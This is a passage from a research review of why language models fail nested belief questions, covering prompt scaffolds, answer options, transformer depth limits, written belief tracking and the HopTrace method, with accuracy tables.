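This makes it unlikely that the model mainly passes information from one name to the next. But the model could still combine the characters after their names reach the final token, and You and colleagues say that their results do not rule out intermediate nested representations. Copying one token at a time could also miss a state that the model spreads over several tokens, because the unchanged tokens would still hold most of it.

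### When a prompt supplies the steps

A model might fail because the prompt doesn't lead it to use an ability it has. Steele and colleagues argue this using two-colour questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, where Ben believes a cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. Guessing between the two colours would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Prompt | Second-order accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Sentence to complete | 9 |
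| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Worked examples first | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | Worked examples first | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, base | Scaffold that names the two steps | 99–100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | 94 |

Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters when they had only a sentence to complete. Models tuned to follow instructions passed from about 7 billion parameters upwards but failed below that, and the commercial models made no mistakes on 60 items each. The base model's score of 9% was far worse than guessing because it nearly always gave the cup's real colour.

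The scaffold listed two steps, Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, but gave no rule for choosing the answer. Since this was enough for near-perfect accuracy, Steele and colleagues argue that the base models already had the necessary representations and that the plain prompt failed to cue them.

The items are too easy to support that conclusion, because the right answer is the same as Ben's own belief, the subject of the scaffold's first step. If that step puts "blue" into the text, the model can repeat it in the second step without representing Anna's view of Ben. The scaffold may therefore supply the computation instead of revealing a stored state. The results do show that the base models can stick with Ben's belief once directed to it. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether base models can combine the two beliefs without a scaffold.

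A three-colour item in which Ben has misled Anna about his belief would be a fairer test, because starting with Ben's belief would show the model the wrong colour. To test whether the base model forms the nested belief without help, a researcher could use scaffolded prompts to train a subspace that controls the answer, then check whether that subspace holds the same content on plain prompts.

Prompts can also teach a model a new strategy. In an experiment with first-order questions, Qwen2.5-3B was given four worked examples and then inferred what a character believed from what that character had seen, with 87% accuracy regardless of the order of events. When the text stated both a belief and the real colour, similar examples made the model's answers depend on which clause came last. Either effect could raise the score, so Steele and colleagues check accuracy separately for each order.

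This check exposed a problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered 88% of the second-order colour items correctly, but its accuracy fell to 57–65% on stories in which an object moves after one character leaves. Its score on these stories differed by 60 to 70 percentage points depending on which of the two places the story mentioned first, so it must have been right about nine times in ten with one order and three times in ten with the other. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97% on the same stories, with a gap of only 7 points.

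Llama's failure could be another case of missing cues, in which Llama has the ability but the new format does not prompt it as the colour items do. A simpler explanation is that Llama never had a general ability and had learned something that works only on items like the colour ones. Adding a scaffold to the second kind of story could help decide between these explanations, as long as it does not give the answer away.

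Answer options are a weaker cue, since they list possible answers without suggesting how to choose. You et al. found that HopToM's seven options raised Gemma's accuracy from 33% to 45% and Qwen3's from 25% to 37%. Guessing among the six real options on every question a model had missed would raise the scores to 44% and 38%. On questions certified as unanswerable from any simpler belief, accuracy rose from 10% to between 24% and 29%, and guessing would give 25%. The options therefore revealed almost no hidden ability in these two models. Claude Opus 5.5 improved much more, and guessing cannot explain its improvement.

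When given answer options, the models also depended less on the story. Hiding the deciding paragraph lowered the score of Gemma's correct answers by 9.0 nats with options and 16.9 without, and Qwen3's by 4.0 with options and 12.5 without. On fifth-order questions, Qwen3's drop was only about one nat. You et al. take this as a sign that the models answered deep questions partly by elimination.

### Whether a model runs out of layers

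A model could also fail because it has too few layers to work out the nested belief, since a late layer can't pass its result back to an earlier one. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats each attention layer as one round of communication between tokens and concludes that a question with k successive links usually needs at least k rounds. If a model has to find Ann's view, then Ben's view within it, then Carol's within that, each character adds a link.

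Writing out steps eases this limit, because each word the model writes is fed back in at the first layer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the steps add little power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but that if it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve sequential problems it probably could not solve otherwise.

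The estimate of one layer per link is too pessimistic, at least for an ideal transformer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies a task in which each lookup determines the next. For example, the string "baebcabebdea" ends in "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

According to *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a transformer can complete k hops with

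⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers. Five hops take four layers, and a thousand take eleven. The saving comes from doing lookups in parallel. In one layer, every letter finds the result one hop away. In the next, each letter fetches the result already stored at that place, which covers two hops, and another layer covers four. The number of layers can't grow more slowly than log k, provided that the model is not too large and an unproven conjecture about parallel computing holds.

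The same shortcut might work for nested beliefs. In a possible-worlds model, a reader can combine Ann's arrows with Ben's, and Carol's with Dan's, then join the two results. This gives the same answer as following the four characters one by one. A language model with several dozen layers therefore has enough depth, in principle, for a fourth-order question. In practice, Llama-3-70B needs about 56 of its 80 layers to answer a first-order question, so much depends on how trained models use their layers.

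Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models use more layers for harder problems. They skipped layers one at a time and measured how each skip changed what later layers computed. They used these effects to weight each layer by its importance, then calculated the average depth. On factual questions with several links, the average depth did not increase with the number of links. In Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the layers had little influence on what the model computed at later tokens and mostly adjusted the probabilities of the next word.

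If nested beliefs work the same way, a model would fail a deep question because it did not use its available layers for extra steps, not because it ran out of layers. The patching results on HopToM are compatible with this, since the first, second and third names reached the final token at similar depths. But the evidence from Csordás and colleagues concerns facts and mathematics, not stories, and many of their measurements use only ten mathematics problems.

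A model that handles each link of a shallow question in its own block of layers may not do so for deep questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that links follow the expected order through the layers in two-link questions, but that this order increasingly breaks down as links are added. Finding this order for [Ann, Ben] would therefore not show that a model handles a fourth-order chain the same way.

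The model may also find the intermediate result too late to use it. To answer which country a book's author was born in, for example, the model first has to recall the author, whom researchers call the bridge entity. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes work in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to use it in the next step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites studies in which higher layers did not use a correctly retrieved bridge entity. In one experiment described in the survey, accuracy improved substantially when researchers added a mechanism that let lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other tokens. This suggests that the model had been finding some intermediate results in layers too high for the next lookup.

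The same delay could produce a shallower-prefix error. If a model found Ann's belief only in a late layer, it might have too few layers left to find what Ann thinks Ben believes, and would output Ann's belief instead. Hiding the paragraph that Ann's belief comes from would then have the large effect that You and colleagues measured, although the underlying problem would be that the model ran out of layers before finishing the chain.

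These studies concern facts that models learned in training, and how a model learned a fact affects whether it can combine that fact with another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A story's facts are all in the prompt, so a model that fails this test might still combine two beliefs from a story. To test directly whether a model forms the right nested answer, a researcher could look for that answer in every layer when the model gives a wrong one.

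### Writing down what each person believes

If nested questions are hard because the model must form the nested belief in a single pass, written reasoning should help most when the model writes out the beliefs themselves. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write different kinds of reasoning before answering questions about belief stories. Each story has 20 actions involving four people, and includes secret observers and people who miss what happens in front of them. About 76% of the questions in the full pool are second-order.

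| What the model writes before answering | Median length, tokens | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence, with a note on what it changed | 648 | 43.8 |
| Only the sentences that change the answer | 38 | 69.4 |
| Every sentence, with the relevant people's beliefs so far | 852 | 86.6 |

Extra tokens alone were not enough, since the model that repeated the story with notes wrote hundreds of them but did no better than guessing. About three quarters of the questions in the pool have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 46% if the test questions had the same mix. Accuracy also fell as the model recorded beliefs less often, until it was no better than without reasoning.

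These results fit the view that writing a belief down saves the model from having to rebuild it later. But writing it down also puts the belief close to the question, which makes it easier to retrieve. Nadgir and colleagues also trained the model on correct belief states computed by a program, which may have taught it to track beliefs in the first place. They report a single accuracy for all the questions, so the gain may be larger or smaller on the nested ones.

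### When a program does the searching

In HopTrace, a model writes the event log and a program searches it. Averaged over four commercial models, this method answers about 73% of HopToM's 900 narrative questions correctly. You et al. changed one part at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Change to HopTrace | Average loss, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Replace the ordered groups in each record with a flat list of witnesses | 23.5 |
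| Search back from one character's own belief to the next, instead of searching separately for each prefix | 39.9 |
| Have the model search the records instead of the program | 20.4 |

HopTrace's score drops most when it uses the shortcut that also fails in the key story. It then scores about 33%, below the 40% that the same models average when they answer the questions directly, so good records help little when the search rule is wrong. This result does not show that the models use the shortcut themselves. Testing that would require comparing their wrong answers with the shortcut's.

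To measure the quality of the models' records, You and colleagues replaced them with correct ones for 90 questions, nine from each of the ten plots. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%. Since the program applies the same rule as the answer key, errors in the records must account for the whole 27-point gap.

You et al. studied how these errors arise in the two open models by hiding story paragraphs to see which ones each record depended on. The record HopTrace selected depended on the deciding paragraph in 89% of cases when its answer was correct, but in only 13% to 26% when it was wrong. Qwen3's records often left out that one character had watched another, or that others wrongly thought someone had learned something.

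When a model answers directly, no program does the search for it, and it may never form anything like these records. It could therefore interpret every event correctly and still fail to find the one that matters. Gemma seems to do this often. On certified questions that no simpler belief answers, it scored 10% directly and 58% with HopTrace, so on at least 48% of them its records led to the right answer even though its direct answer was wrong. Qwen3 scored 10% and 31%, so its equivalent figure is at least 21%. Most of these direct errors probably did not come from misreading the story.

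But HopTrace gives the model a cue about what to look for, lets it write at length and does the search for it. Because all three change at once, Gemma's improvement doesn't show whether its original errors came from a missing cue, too few steps or a faulty search.

Having the models search the records themselves removes one of these differences. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 do almost as well this way as with the program, so written records seem to be most of what they need. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score 34.4% and 29.2%, no better than when they answer directly. When the program searches the records these two models wrote, it finds the right answer about 73% of the time, so the models have trouble finding the right event even when the events are written out.
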